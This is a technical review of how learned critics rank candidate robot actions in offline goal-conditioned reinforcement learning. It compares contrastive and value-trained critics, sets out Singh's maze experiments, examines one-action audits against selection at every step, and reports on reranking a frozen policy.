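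Suppose the direct route gives a 5% chance of drawing the goal as a positive example, a detour gives 2%, and the goal makes up 0.1% of negative examples. The ideal scores are $\log 50=3.9$ and $\log 20=3.0$. A critic that swapped them would still correctly score the goal as more likely after either action than among negative examples. On these examples, it would lose only about 2% of the improvement in loss that a perfect critic makes over one that scores everything 0. Training on limited data may not correct an error with so little effect on the loss, but best-of-K would then choose the detour whenever both actions were in the set.

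*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) describes an extreme version called the density-chasm problem. When two distributions barely overlap, a classifier can be right almost every time while its estimate of their ratio is far off. In the paper's example, a one-parameter model trained on 10,000 samples from a very narrow Gaussian and a broad one still ended up far from the true ratio. The error shrank only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially. The problem appeared when the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. Singh does not measure this divergence for robot data, so the density chasm is a plausible but untested cause of misordered actions there.

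Some critics divide the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. This gives the vectors' *cosine*, which lies between −1 and 1, whereas the ideal score is unbounded. Singh's cosine critic divides the cosine by 0.1 during training, which widens the range to between −10 and 10. A bounded score could still rank the actions correctly, and selection depends only on the ranking, but the proof no longer guarantees that training will produce that ranking.

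The choice of loss matters too. Many contrastive critics use the InfoNCE loss, which trains the network to pick the goal that followed a given state and action from a list of goals. Adding the same number to every score on the list leaves this loss unchanged. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the ideal score therefore contains an arbitrary term $-\log c(s,a)$, which can differ between actions, so even a perfectly trained critic may give the highest score to a bad action. They add a penalty that pushes $c(s,a)$ towards 1. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024), which compares ten contrastive losses in online learning, calls this penalty essential. The comparison can also be reversed, so that the network picks the right state-action pair for a given goal. The arbitrary term then depends only on the goal and cannot affect the order of actions, as Park, Son and colleagues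 explain in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026). Singh's critics also avoid the problem, because they use the original yes-or-no loss.

A fall that ends the episode creates a different bias. Training can draw positive examples only from the steps before the fall, and it draws as many from a short episode as from a long one. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this inflates the value of actions that lead to an early fall. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first 20 steps hold only 18% of the total discount weight, but if the episode ends there, standard training treats them as if they held all of it. An action after which the robot reaches the goal and then collapses can therefore score as well as one after which it stays upright.

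### Four critics and a point in the plane

In Singh's controlled problem, a point moves in a plane. An action is a displacement, so the next state is $s'=s+a$, and the value of an action is minus the distance from where the point lands to the goal:

$$Q(s,a,g)=-\lVert s+a-g\rVert .$$

The dataset has 20,000 transitions, and all its actions lie in a disk of radius 0.40 centred on zero. In the test, the point starts at the origin and the goal is at most 0.24 away, so the best possible action is always well inside the disk.

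The proposal is designed to sample outside the data. It draws each coordinate from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.48, which puts 71% of the candidates outside the disk. A set of 256 still contains about 75 actions inside the disk, and by a rough calculation the best one is about 0.04 from the goal. A proposal cloned from the data would produce far fewer actions outside the disk. The experiment therefore shows how critics score off-support actions, but not how often such actions would appear among the candidates in practice.

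The value-trained critic learns by temporal differences, much like IQL. The raw bilinear critic uses the plain dot product, and the cosine critic uses a bounded version of that product. The hybrid adds a value-learning loss during training but still selects actions by cosine score. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five training runs.

| Selection by | Candidate regret | Selected actions outside the disk |
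|---|---|---|
| Value-trained critic | 0.078 ± 0.053 | 1 ± 2% |
| Raw bilinear critic | 0.978 ± 0.106 | 94 ± 8% |
| Cosine critic | 0.644 ± 0.346 | 60 ± 37% |
| Hybrid critic | 0.856 ± 0.236 | 78 ± 22% |
| Random draw | 0.570 | 71% |

All three contrastive critics do much worse than standing still, which would leave the point at most 0.24 from the goal. The raw bilinear critic's choices land about 1.0 away on average. To miss such a close goal by that much, its actions must on average be nearly twice as long as the longest one in the dataset. A likely reason is that the dot product is unbounded, so a score that rises with action length inside the disk can keep rising outside it.

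Only the raw bilinear critic is clearly worse than a random draw. The cosine critic's runs vary so much that its average is indistinguishable from chance, and the hybrid falls in between. Errors unrelated to true value cannot make the selected action worse than a random one, so the raw bilinear critic must have systematically overrated bad actions.

As $K$ grew, the winning scores of all three contrastive critics rose while the true values of the actions they chose fell. This is over-optimisation, and it fits the earlier counting argument. The value-trained critic's choices stayed close to the best available action throughout. Singh also tried disks of radius 0.25 and 0.55 and found the same pattern.

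The comparison favours the value-trained critic because its training rewards were equal to minus the distance from the goal, which is what the test measures. The contrastive critics only learned which goal the dataset listed for each action. In half of the data, the action points towards that goal but has a random length unrelated to the goal's distance. In the other half, the action is entirely random. A contrastive critic could learn from this data which way to go, but not how far. Singh's claim that an optimal contrastive score would order the candidates correctly does not follow from the data as the paper describes them.

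A critic that always chose the right direction and ignored length would have a regret of about 0.4, given the typical length of the candidates. The missing information about distance may therefore explain much of the gap between the contrastive critics and the value-trained one, but it does not explain why the raw bilinear critic did so much worse than chance.

### Ranking 64 actions in a maze

Singh then used *OGBench* (2024), a set of simulated goal-reaching tasks with fixed datasets. In PointMaze, the system steers a point through a two-dimensional maze. AntMaze replaces the point with a four-legged robot, and HumanoidMaze with a humanoid that has 21 degrees of freedom.

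Each test case, or *query*, paired a state with a goal that the recorded robot reached up to 60 steps later. Each maze had 1,500 queries. For each query, a diffusion policy trained on the data generated five sets of 64 actions, and all critics ranked the same sets.

No formula gives the true values here, so Singh used a judge, made up of three separately trained copies of a goal-conditioned IQL critic. The judge's value for an action was the average of the three. This is only informative if the copies agree with one another better than they would by accident, so Singh set conditions for using the judge before looking at any scores from the critics under test:

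- **For a query.** The spread of the judge's values across the 64 candidates, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, had to be more than twice the typical standard error among the three copies. A query was *resolvable* if most of its five sets met this condition.
- **For a maze.** At least half of the queries, and at least 100, had to be resolvable, either overall or within one range of goal distances. The copies' rankings also had to have an average correlation of at least 0.70.

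Only PointMaze passed. Its copies had a correlation of 0.88, and it qualified because 56% of the queries with distant goals were resolvable. Across all distances, 46% were resolvable, or 688 queries. In AntMaze the correlation was 0.55, and at most 27% of queries in any distance range were resolvable. In HumanoidMaze the correlation was 0.42, and the maximum was 5%. Singh rightly drew no conclusions about action ordering from those two mazes, but this leaves PointMaze, where the agent is just a moving point, as the only test on a standard task.

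The results for the 688 resolvable PointMaze queries use Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. Normalised regret is 0 for the judge's top-ranked candidate and 1 for an average one.

| Critic | Rank correlation with the judge | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|
| Value-trained | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Raw bilinear | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Hybrid | 0.37 | 0.76 |
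| Cosine | 0.23 | 1.15 |

Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.23 means that the cosine critic orders about 61% of pairs the same way as the judge, but its top choice is still worse than the average candidate. It does somewhat better on the resolvable queries with distant goals, where its regret is 0.79. Across all 1,500 queries, every critic scores lower, but the value-trained one is still well ahead, at 0.83 against 0.34 for raw bilinear. When Singh executed the selected actions, the critics differed much less, and the next section examines why.

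The value-trained critic is itself a goal-conditioned IQL network, so it is almost a fourth copy of the judge. Its score of 0.90 shows that networks trained the same way on the same data produce similar rankings, which could happen even if they all made the same mistake. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) reports one such mistake, in which a related value-trained critic with a standard network gave high values to positions close to the goal in a straight line but on the other side of a wall. The agreement condition would not catch an error that all three copies shared.

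The contrastive critics' correlations with the judge may also be lower partly because they estimate a different quantity. An ideal contrastive critic measures how likely the data-collecting policy is to reach the goal, while IQL's expectile loss, with $\tau=0.9$ here, estimates the value under a better policy. The two can rank some actions differently even if both are correct. The low correlations are still informative because the judge is at least independent of the contrastive critics.

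Policy results are another reason not to generalise from PointMaze. *OGBench* reports how often policies reach the goal after training with each kind of critic. On the standard medium-sized mazes, goal-conditioned IQL does better than the contrastive method in PointMaze (53% against 29%). The contrastive method does better in AntMaze (95% against 71%) and HumanoidMaze (60% against 27%). These policies learned from the critic in advance and did not choose among samples, so the figures do not measure how well the critic orders actions. However, they show that contrastive critics can be useful for control in the two mazes where Singh's judge was too unreliable to use.

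### Is it the training or the network?

The value-trained critic differs from the contrastive ones in both its network and its training. A bilinear critic processes the goal separately and combines it with the state and action only in the final dot product. The value-trained critic feeds all three into one multilayer perceptron (MLP), so it can model more complicated interactions between them. To separate the effects of network and training, Singh trained both kinds of network with both methods on PointMaze. Each cell gives the rank correlation with the judge, followed by the normalised regret.

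| | Bilinear network | Joint MLP |
|---|---|---|
| **Contrastive training** | 0.41, 0.66 | 0.46, 0.56 |
| **Value training** | 0.70, 0.33 | 0.90, 0.04 |

Changing the training method raises the correlation by 0.29 with the bilinear network and by 0.44 with the MLP. Changing the network adds only 0.05 under contrastive training and 0.20 under value training. The weaker value-trained critic also beats the stronger contrastive one on both measures. This is good evidence that most of the difference comes from the training method. The exact sizes of these effects are less certain, because the judge is also a value-trained MLP and may bias the results towards critics that resemble it. The contrastive MLP was also trained with only 127 negative examples for each positive one, against 1,023 for the bilinear critic.

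A much deeper network might still help a contrastive critic. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) found that in a maze, a 4-layer critic's scores mostly followed the straight-line distance to the goal, even through a wall, while a 64-layer critic's scores followed the corridors. However, these critics learned online. In the paper's preliminary offline tests on OGBench, depth brought little benefit, and 4-layer networks often did best.

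*Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that learned values often put the states along a route in the wrong order when the goal is far away, because the training targets become noisier with distance. Singh's result is therefore best read as a comparison for goals up to 60 steps away in a simple maze.

### Why bounding the score helped once and hurt once

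In the controlled problem, replacing the dot product with a cosine reduced regret from 0.98 to 0.64. In PointMaze, the same change increased normalised regret from 0.66 to 1.15. The results probably differ because the candidates come from different sources. In the controlled problem, most candidates are off-support, and the cosine's bound stops the score from growing without limit as actions get longer. The PointMaze candidates come from a policy that imitates the data, so most are on-support. There is little extrapolation to prevent, and the bound mainly distorts the scores.

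Singh attributes the loss in PointMaze to discarded information about the scale of the score, but a further test suggests that this is only part of the cause. Singh measured how well scores tracked the number of steps to the goal in recorded data. In PointMaze, the raw bilinear critic had a rank correlation of 0.27. Taking the cosine of the same trained vectors lowered it to 0.16, but a critic trained with the cosine from the start reached only 0.06. The length of the state-action vector by itself had almost no correlation with progress. Much of the damage therefore seems to happen during training, and returning to the dot product afterwards does not repair it.

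Bounded scores can work well in other settings. Park and colleagues used critics whose vectors all have length 1, which bounds the scores, to train a robot to build towers of up to eight cubes. The robot learned online, though, so it could try overrated actions and correct their scores.

### Near-perfect marks on a different test

The usual test for a contrastive critic is *goal retrieval*. It measures the probability that, for the same state and action, the critic gives a higher score to a goal the robot later reached than to an unrelated goal. Singh's raw and cosine critics achieved between 0.96 and 1.00 on eight OGBench tasks, which included stacking cubes, opening drawers and solving button puzzles with a robot arm.

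The value-trained critic ranked actions best, but it did worse at retrieval in all four navigation tasks where Singh tested it, so choosing a critic by retrieval score would have ruled it out. The gap was largest in PointMaze when the unrelated goal came from a trajectory that passed close to the current state. There, the value-trained critic scored 0.51, barely above chance, compared with 0.67 for raw bilinear and 0.64 for cosine.

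The two critics differ in a similar way on the test of progress towards the goal, which is the source of the 0.27 above. In the three mazes, the raw bilinear critic's correlations were between 0.22 and 0.27, and the value-trained critic's were between 0.60 and 0.79. The fixed sets of candidates are better evidence, however, because this test mixes different goals. The ideal contrastive score includes the term $-\log p(g)$, which is higher for rarely visited goals and would lower even a perfect contrastive critic's correlation on this test.

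One model can both retrieve well and track progress. Singh trained a model with a cosine output for retrieval and a separate value-trained output. In the three mazes, its retrieval scores stayed above 0.96, and its value output tracked progress about as well as the value-trained critic did. When the two outputs shared most of their network, the progress correlation in HumanoidMaze fell from 0.79 to 0.16. Singh did not test whether this model also ranks actions well for a fixed goal.

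### What to check before using a contrastive critic

The loss is the easiest thing to check. If the critic learned to pick the right goal from a list, its loss needs a penalty on the arbitrary term $c(s,a)$. Without that penalty, even unlimited data would not guarantee that the critic ranks actions correctly. If accidents can end episodes, the scores also need a correction for the futures they cut off.

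The main test is the one described earlier, on candidates from the robot's own proposal, but with both the state and the goal held fixed. Repeating it with larger candidate sets, up to the intended $K$, shows whether the critic's choices get worse. If the true values have to come from a learned judge, several copies of the judge should give the same ranking, and it should preferably be trained by a different method from the critic.

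Without true values or a reliable judge, recorded successes still provide a simpler check. *RankQ* (2026) measures how often a critic scores an action from a successful episode above altered or random alternatives. The offline methods CQL and Cal-QL did well when the alternatives were random or very noisy, but less well when they were slightly noisy or rearranged. The alternatives should therefore include actions close to the good one, since a cloned policy will mostly produce such candidates.

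## When later control hides a bad choice: executing one selected action from a restored state

The critics that ranked actions so differently in PointMaze led to similar outcomes when Singh executed their choices. But a critic chose only one action per episode, and a policy that ignored the critics controlled the rest. Outcomes could still differ greatly if the critic chose every action.

### One chosen action, then the same policy for every critic

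A simulator can restore an earlier state and run several different actions from it. For each query, Singh's program restored the recorded state and executed the action that one critic had picked from 64 candidates. A diffusion policy, called the *continuation policy*, then chose all later actions. The program repeated this for the other critics' choices and for a candidate drawn at random from the same set. The return was $\gamma^{T}$, with $\gamma=0.99$, if the robot reached the goal at step $T$, and 0 if it had not arrived after 300 steps.

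The continuation policy samples its actions, so two episodes can end differently even if they begin with the same action. To reduce this noise, Singh gave the continuation policy the same random draws after every critic's choice, a technique called *common random numbers*. Each action's result is an average over five episodes.

| | Queries | Gain in return over a random candidate | Half-width of the 95% interval |
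|---|---|---|---|
| **PointMaze** | 102 | Value-trained 0.012, raw bilinear 0.007, hybrid 0.005, cosine about 0 | 0.004 to 0.006 |
| **AntMaze** | 102 | Between −0.018 and 0.012, depending on the critic | 0.025 to 0.027 |
| **HumanoidMaze** | 408 | Between −0.002 and 0.001, depending on the critic | 0.008 to 0.010 |

On PointMaze, the value-trained critic beat the cosine critic by 0.013 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.020) and the hybrid by 0.007 (0.001 to 0.014). It led the raw bilinear critic by 0.005, with an interval that includes zero and extends up to 0.011, even though its rank correlation with the judge was 0.90 and the bilinear critic's was 0.41. The audit used only one trained copy of each critic, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs.

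### What a difference near zero can mean

A rough calculation suggests that the PointMaze audit had too little data to tell whether the value-trained critic's ranking advantage carried over into execution. By the judge's values, over all 1,500 queries, the value-trained critic achieved about 89% of the possible improvement over an average candidate, and the raw bilinear critic about 20%. If 89% corresponds to the measured gain of 0.012, then 20% corresponds to about 0.003, and the expected lead is 0.009. The measured interval contains both 0.009 and zero, so the result doesn't establish that the continuation policy wiped out the advantage.

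A single action could also improve the return only slightly. The goals were roughly 25 recorded steps away on average. At that distance the return is about 0.78, and arriving one step sooner adds about 0.008. If one action can move the point at most one step forwards or backwards, the returns of the best and worst actions differ by about 0.016. A gain of 0.012 over a random candidate is therefore large for a single action.

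In AntMaze the intervals are about five times as wide as in PointMaze, so a gain of 0.012 would not have shown up. Interval widths shrink with the square root of the number of queries, and getting the half-width below 0.012 would have taken around 500. The value-trained critic did beat the hybrid in AntMaze, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.053. Singh treats this result as marginal because it is one of twelve comparisons.

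In HumanoidMaze, by contrast, the intervals are narrow enough to rule out an average gain of 0.012. The candidates may hardly differ in value, or the critics may be unable to pick the better ones. The selected action may also give the robot a better start than a random action, with the continuation policy then making up the difference. Later control hides an effect only in this last case. Singh's data cannot separate these explanations, because the judge was unreliable in this maze and the audit did not execute the other candidates. A gain of 0.012 is also worth more than a full step of travel, so smaller losses that add up over an episode would have gone unnoticed.

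Executing every candidate shows more clearly how much the choice between them matters. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested Cosmos Policy, a robot model that generates 32 actions at a time together with images of their predicted result. They restored 48 states from simulated kitchen tasks and, from each state, executed the first 16 actions of 16 different candidates, always followed by the same continuation policy. In 42 of the 48 states, all 16 candidates led to the same outcome, so no critic could have changed it by choosing among them. The reported percentages imply that the robot always succeeded in 32 of these states and always failed in the other 10.

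In the other six states, 17 of the 96 candidates succeeded. Picking a successful candidate wherever one existed would have raised the success rate from 68.9% with random choice to 79.2%. Some of that improvement may be luck, because Yuan and colleagues ran each candidate only once. If every candidate in a state had the same 18% chance of success, 16 attempts would usually include a success, but no critic could have identified it in advance. Running each candidate with several random seeds would show how much of the improvement depends on the choice of action.

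### Adding up the cost of every decision

A standard identity relates the effect of one choice to the effect of choosing at every step. Let $\pi$ be the continuation policy and $\pi'$ a policy that lets the critic choose every action. Write $V^{\pi}(s)$ for the expected return from state $s$ under $\pi$. The *advantage* of an action,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s),$$

is the return gained by taking that action once and following $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. If $J$ is a policy's expected return, then

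$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi'}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

This is the *performance difference lemma*, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford in 2002. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof. The advantage at step $t$ is the average of $r_t+\gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})-V^{\pi}(s_t)$. When we multiply this by $\gamma^t and sum over the steps, the value of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, which leaves the return of $\pi'$ minus $V^{\pi}(s_0)$, the difference in return between the two policies.

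In Singh's audit, every action after the first comes from $\pi$. These actions have an average advantage of zero under $\pi$ itself, so the audit measures only the $t=0$ term of a sum that may have hundreds of terms.

Suppose the goal is 100 steps away and $\gamma=0.99$, so the continuation policy achieves a return of $0.99^{100}=0.366$. The critic picks an action that makes only 0.8 of a normal step's progress. If the continuation policy then takes over, the robot arrives 0.2 steps late and the return falls by about 0.0007. If the critic picks such an action every time, the robot takes 125 steps and the return falls to 0.285, a loss of about 0.08. The identity gives the same total loss as a sum of 125 terms, which shrink from 0.00074 to 0.00057.

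A loss of 0.0007 is far too small for the audit to detect. If the noise were as large as in PointMaze, narrowing the interval to that size would take about 5,000 queries. A loss of 0.08 is more than a fifth of the total return.

Multiplying the result of a one-action test by the number of steps still doesn't reliably estimate the total loss in return. The later terms depend on the states that $\pi'$ visits, which may be quite unlike those in the test. If the critic's choices lead the robot into unfamiliar states, later errors may be much larger than the first.

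### When later control hides the cost

A single bad choice reduces the return only slightly if the robot can undo it. If it can get back on course with $k$ extra steps, it loses at most a fraction $1-\gamma^k$ of the return. In the example, a full step in the wrong direction delays arrival by two steps and reduces the return by about 0.007.

Work on imitation learning calls this property *recoverability*. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) calls a problem $u$-recoverable if an expert loses at most $u$ from one deviation, in contrast to a "car crash" from which even the expert could not recover. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) analyses how errors add up over an episode of $T$ steps when an imitator errs at a rate $\varepsilon$. If recovery takes $k$ steps and the imitator has learned to recover, the total performance loss is of order $kT\varepsilon$. If recovery is impossible,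 the loss can reach order $T^2\varepsilon$. With 200 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and recovery in five steps, these losses are 1 and 40, ignoring constants.

A behaviour-cloned policy may fail to recover from a bad action even when a single correct action would be enough, because the demonstrations may never show that action. The policy that takes over after the selected action therefore has to be competent in the states that a bad choice leads to. A very weak policy can also hide a bad choice, because the robot then fails whatever the first action was.

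Frequent observation helps only if the policy responds correctly to what it observes. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested this on twelve simulated manipulation tasks by adding a small error to one action and tracking how far the robot strayed from its undisturbed path. The robot either replayed the rest of its planned actions without new observations or replanned at every step, using the same random draws in the disturbed and undisturbed runs. Replanning rarely turned a growing deviation into one that clearly shrank.

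Goyal measured distance from a path rather than success, and a gripper that stays slightly off its path may still pick up the cup. The injected errors were random noise matched in size to the policy's typical errors, whereas a critic may select much larger ones. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a policy will correct a bad choice just because it observes the new state.

Replanning more often can lower performance. *SEAR* (2026), a reinforcement learning method that generates action chunks, had low success rates when the robot executed only about one action before replanning, because the policy often paused. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) reports that, for contrastive critics trained on three-action chunks, there was no significant overall difference offline between replanning after every action and executing the whole chunk, although results varied between environments.

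The continuation policy in Singh's audit does not use the critic, so if the critic scores a detour highest, the robot takes one step of it and then returns to ordinary behaviour. In normal use, the critic would also be used to select the next action, and would probably score the same detour highest again. Leaving the critic out of the continuation makes the comparison of single actions cleaner, but it also removes this repetition.

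The last condition concerns how success is measured. In the worked example, the robot arrives after 125 steps instead of 100. If success means arriving within 300 steps, both policies score 100%. The delay doesn't affect the success rate, but it would still lower the discounted return.

### When the cost shows

One bad choice can lose almost the whole return if its effect is irreversible. Suppose 1% of the critic's choices make the robot fall for good and the rest are as good as the continuation policy's. In a one-action test from 100 steps away, the average loss is only 0.0037, less than the half-width of any PointMaze interval. A test with 102 queries would contain about one fall. If the critic chooses all 100 actions, 63% of episodes end in a fall and the expected return drops from 0.37 to 0.13. For this kind of error, the worst outcomes in a one-action test are more informative than the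 average.

Longer action chunks make a bad choice easier to detect, because the robot executes more of it before the next decision. If the critic picks a chunk of 16 actions that each make 0.8 of a step's progress, the robot arrives 3.2 steps late and loses about 0.012. That is 16 times the loss from a single slow action, and large enough for the PointMaze audit to detect. The total loss over the episode is still about 0.08, but it is spread over eight decisions instead of 125.

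This calculation assumes that errors do not compound across the actions in a chunk, but they can. In human demonstrations, Goyal found that deviations grew at median rates from 0.009 per step for moving a can to 0.017 for fitting a nut onto a peg. At 0.017, a deviation grows by about half over 24 steps. The growth usually came early, so rates measured over a few steps overestimate growth over longer periods. In most states the rate was too small or too uncertain to classify.

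Errors also add up when they are consistently in the same direction. A robot whose steps alternate between 0.8 and 1.2 times the normal length still covers a distance of 100 normal steps in about 100 steps, but it needs 125 if every step is 0.8 times the normal length. Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, measured a similar effect in a simulated wheeled robot following a path. (This is Amritpal Singh, not the Singh who ran the critic experiments.) They gave the controller position estimates whose errors had the same root-mean-square size, 0.30 m, but different patterns. A rapidly alternating error put the robot 0.25 m off the path, while a persistent displacement put it 0.64 m off.

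These errors were in the robot's estimate of its position, but critics are likely to make persistent errors too, because a trained critic is a fixed function. If it overrates leftward movements in one state, it will probably overrate them in the next state, which is very similar. Drawing new candidates does not help, because the critic will again rank the leftward ones highest.

### When the critic also decides how long to commit

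Some systems use critics to decide how many actions to execute before looking again. Gireesh, Ju and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a robot can safely commit to a long sequence while its arm moves through free space, but needs short ones near contact, where small errors can have irreversible effects. Their method samples several chunks and scores the first $k$ actions of each, for several values of $k$. It cannot compare the raw critic values directly, because discounting makes them larger for small $k$ and the method would nearly always choose the shortest commitment. It therefore uses

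$$\frac{Q^k(s,a_{1:k})-V^k(s)}{\gamma^k},$$

where $V^k(s)$ is a learned baseline for sequences of that length. The method then rescales the scores so that each length has the same spread, and picks the highest.

Gireesh and colleagues also derive a bound on how much return this selector can lose compared with one that always picks the best length. Leaving out powers of $\gamma$, which are close to 1 for short chunks, the loss is at most

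$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta}\cdot R\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest combined error of the critic and its baseline, $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in advantage between the best length and the next best, and $R$ is the largest possible advantage. The first factor bounds the chance of a wrong choice, the second bounds the loss from one, and the third is the discounted number of decisions, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. As in the return-difference identity, the losses from separate decisions add up over the episode.

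Gireesh and colleagues also prove that the selector always picks the right length if $\varepsilon$ is below $\Delta/2$. Above that threshold, the bound's first factor is at least 1, so the bound allows a mistake at every decision. With $R=0.05$, it then allows a loss of at least 5 on a task where the return may never exceed 1. Their analysis therefore does not support their interpretation of the bound as showing that the loss grows in proportion to the critic's error. The bound confirms that selection errors can accumulate, but it does not usefully estimate how much return a real critic will lose.

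Longer commitments also reduce the number of decisions. With a discount of 0.99, the discounted total is 100 decisions when choosing at every step and about 7 when choosing every 16 steps. This leaves fewer chances for the critic to make a mistake, but the robot follows each bad choice for longer.

In tests on 24 simulated tabletop tasks with a large vision-language-action model, the method that adapts chunk length succeeded in 63.2% of episodes. A method that always chose among 16-action chunks reached 55.5%, one that used four-action chunks reached 46.1%, and the original model reached 47.6%. Adapting the length seems useful, but shorter chunks are evidently not better in general. The methods also trained their critics differently, and separate experiments showed that training critics for several lengths helps even without adaptive selection. The adaptive method's gain is therefore only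 indirect evidence about irreversible errors near contact.

*Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a more direct test. Starting from the same state each time, a simulator executes either a shorter or a longer part of one chunk and then follows the learned policy. The returns show which length was better. The longer part was better in most comparisons in a puzzle task, but neither length was generally better in HumanoidMaze. The critic predicted the better length more accurately than always choosing the longer part or always choosing the shorter one.

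### Testing without the feedback the robot will have

An offline test can also exaggerate errors if it leaves out corrections that the robot would receive in use. In their main experiment, Raghavan and Singh compared six ways of estimating a robot's position from its wheel movements and occasional sightings of landmarks. Under 24 sensing conditions, they ranked the six by prediction error in offline tests, and again by how closely the robot followed its path when a controller used each estimate.

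When the offline test covered 80 steps without any landmark sightings, its ranking of the estimators had a correlation of only 0.32 with their ranking in use. The estimator that ranked first offline was not the best in use under any of the 24 conditions. When the estimators could use available sightings at every step, the correlation over 80 steps was 0.90. Over five steps it was at least 0.90 with or without sightings, because the estimates had little time to drift. Large errors in a long blind prediction may therefore matter little to a robot that regularly corrects its estimate.

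Matching the feedback schedule is not a complete solution, however. When Raghavan and Singh repeated part of the study with a different controller, a 20-step test without sightings identified the best estimator in 9 of 24 conditions. A test with all the sightings did so in only 6, although its overall ranking was slightly more accurate. Letting the predicted position steer a simulated robot, still without sightings, gave the least accurate ranking, so adding the controller to an offline test did not make up for the missing measurements.

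A long simulated plan can overestimate the harm from a critic's errors because it never receives a new observation, while a one-action test can underestimate it because a policy that ignores the critic controls every later step.

### Which test to use

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranking a fixed set of candidates** | How well the critic orders actions in the same state | Whether the differences matter once the robot acts |
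| **Executing one selected action** | The return gained or lost through that choice, given the continuation policy | The cost of making similar errors again and again |
| **Selecting at every step** | The effect of the critic on the complete system | Which decisions caused a gain or loss |

The most important test for deployment is selection at every step. Yuan and colleagues ran this test on 24 kitchen tasks, using Cosmos Policy's value estimates to choose among four candidates at each decision. The robot succeeded in 66.8% of episodes, compared with 65.9% in a separate run without selection. The range for the difference, −1.5 to 3.2 percentage points, includes both a small loss and a moderate gain.

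A further one-choice test helps to explain the weak result. Better candidates existed in some states, but the value estimates rarely identified them. When all 32 actions of each candidate were executed, choosing the best candidate would have given a success rate of 59.4%, against 50.2% for a random choice. Choosing by value estimate gave 51.6%, a gain of only 1.4 of the 9.2 points available. Selecting at every step can also reveal a severe failure, as with the robot policy discussed later, whose performance collapses under best-of-K.

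If selection at every step lowers the return, restored states can help locate the cause. The performance difference lemma also holds with the two policies' roles exchanged, which is the form that *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* uses. One restores states that the unsearched policy visited, executes either the critic's choice or a random candidate, and in both cases lets the critic choose every later action. The discounted differences in return between these two options, summed over an episode's steps, equal the full difference in return between the two policies. Running complete episodes takes less computation to find the total, but the separate differences show in which states the critic's choices lower the return.

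## Reranking on OGBench: success that rises and then falls with K

Lin and colleagues used a critic to choose the action at every step of 30 OGBench tasks. In two environments, they varied the number of candidate actions, $K$, from 1 to 32. They argue for reranking, and their average results are good, but in one of the two environments success falls once $K$ exceeds 4.

### The case for a frozen proposal

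Many offline methods train the policy and the critic together, and each update moves the policy towards actions that the critic scores highly, including those it overrates. Lin and colleagues instead train a flow policy purely by imitation, freeze it, and use a separately trained critic to choose among the policy's samples. They call this *decoupled policy extraction*.

Because the policy is frozen, training cannot move it towards the critic's errors. Best-of-K sampling can still favour actions whose value the critic overestimates, but it never makes an action more than $K$ times as likely as it was under the frozen policy. A policy trained against the critic has no such fixed limit.

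Lin and colleagues measured drift in AntSoccer, where a four-legged robot has to move a ball to a goal. They trained one diffusion policy by imitation and two with an additional critic term. They projected the actions onto two dimensions and marked a region that should contain 95% of the imitation policy's actions. About 7% of that policy's actions fell outside the region, compared with 17% and 31% for the policies trained with a critic. The actions outside the region tended to have higher critic scores, which supports the idea that the critic caused the policies to drift.

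Existing methods usually limit drift with a penalty. CQL, for example, lowers the critic's values for unfamiliar actions. On Cube-Double, where a robot arm must move two cubes into place, a penalty weight of 2 kept the actions closest to the data, but success was highest at a weight of 10. Lin and colleagues conclude that joint training forces a trade-off between staying near the data and choosing valuable actions, and that decoupling avoids it. It does so during training, but the choice of $K$ brings the trade-off back at execution.

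The main comparison uses an IQL critic. Each figure is the success rate in per cent, averaged over an environment's five tasks.

| | Imitation only | Policy trained with the critic | Frozen policy, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AntMaze-Large** | 25 | 31 | 34 |
| **HumanoidMaze-Medium** | 7 | 19 | 50 |
| **AntSoccer-Arena** | 15 | 78 | 93 |
| **Cube-Double** | 6 | 67 | 79 |
| **Scene-Play** | 31 | 64 | 71 |
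| **Puzzle-4x4** | 1 | 28 | 84 |
| **Average** | 14 | 47.9 | 68.5 |

Reranking the frozen policy does better in all six environments. Puzzle-4x4, where the arm presses buttons to set a grid of lights, accounts for almost half of the average gain. Without it, the averages would be 52% and 65%, still a clear improvement.

The comparison changes both how the policy is trained and whether its samples are reranked, because the policy trained with the critic executes a single sample. When Lin and colleagues reranked that policy's samples too, its success on Puzzle-4x4 rose from 32.0% to 71.6%, compared with 78.2% for the frozen policy. Most of the improvement on this task therefore comes from reranking, and the remaining 7 points are within the variation between training runs.

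The advantage also depends on the critic. Policies trained directly against a contrastive critic reached 88% success in AntMaze-Large and 69% in HumanoidMaze-Medium, compared with 49% and 61% for the best reranked policies. However, the contrastive policies almost never solved Puzzle-4x4.

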